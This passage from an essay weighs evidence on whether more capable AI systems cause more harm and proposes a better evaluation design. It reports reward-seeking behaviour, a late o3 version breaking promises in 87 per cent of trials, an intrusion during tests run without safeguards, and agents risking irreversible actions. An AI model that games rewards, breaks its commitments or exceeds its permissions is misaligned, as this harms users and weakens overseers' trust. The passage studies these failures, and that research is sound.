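The rows about fixed rules and human error show why pooled counts are such poor evidence on this question. Better language models don't correct a miscoded formula, though they might help someone find the fault. Human error could plausibly rise or fall as systems improve. A more reliable system gives its supervisor fewer mistakes to catch, but the supervisor may also pay less attention, as Uber's test driver did.

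Yampolskiy's prediction therefore has some support, but for a narrower set of failures than the list covers. Højmark and colleagues' results are a good reason to check every new model for reward-seeking, but they don't suggest that image-tagging mistakes will become more common. Hoffmann's scepticism about using capability to predict harm is reasonable for faults in fixed rules, but it should not reassure anyone about failures that further training may encourage.

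### What laboratory results cannot show about deployed harm

An experiment measures how often a model fails on tasks that researchers chose. It provides evidence about the failure rate in the equation for recorded incidents, but not about exposure or reporting, and it rarely shows how much harm a failure would cause. The late version of o3 broke its promise in 87 per cent of trials because the researchers had made it choose between keeping the promise and completing the task, a choice that few users' requests require.

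Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The difference between the percentages for the two beliefs is therefore more informative than either percentage alone. Neither percentage estimates how often o3 users encountered a broken promise. OpenAI also gave the released model safety training that these versions lacked.

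Deployment usually adds safeguards, so testing a model without them could greatly overstate the risk to ordinary users. OpenAI, for example, left its customer protections out of the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. But a laboratory test can also understate the risk. Højmark and colleagues mostly used short programming tasks, while companies now give agents much longer ones, where more random errors can build up and the agent has more chances to do something irreversible.

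A better test would run an old model and a new one on the same random sample of real users' tasks, in copies of the software where neither could do damage. Researchers could then record which failures the usual safeguards stopped and how serious the others would have been. The developer's logs would show how often people ask for each kind of task, supplying the exposure figure that incident databases lack. Outsiders can design such a study, but only developers and their large customers have the logs to carry it out.
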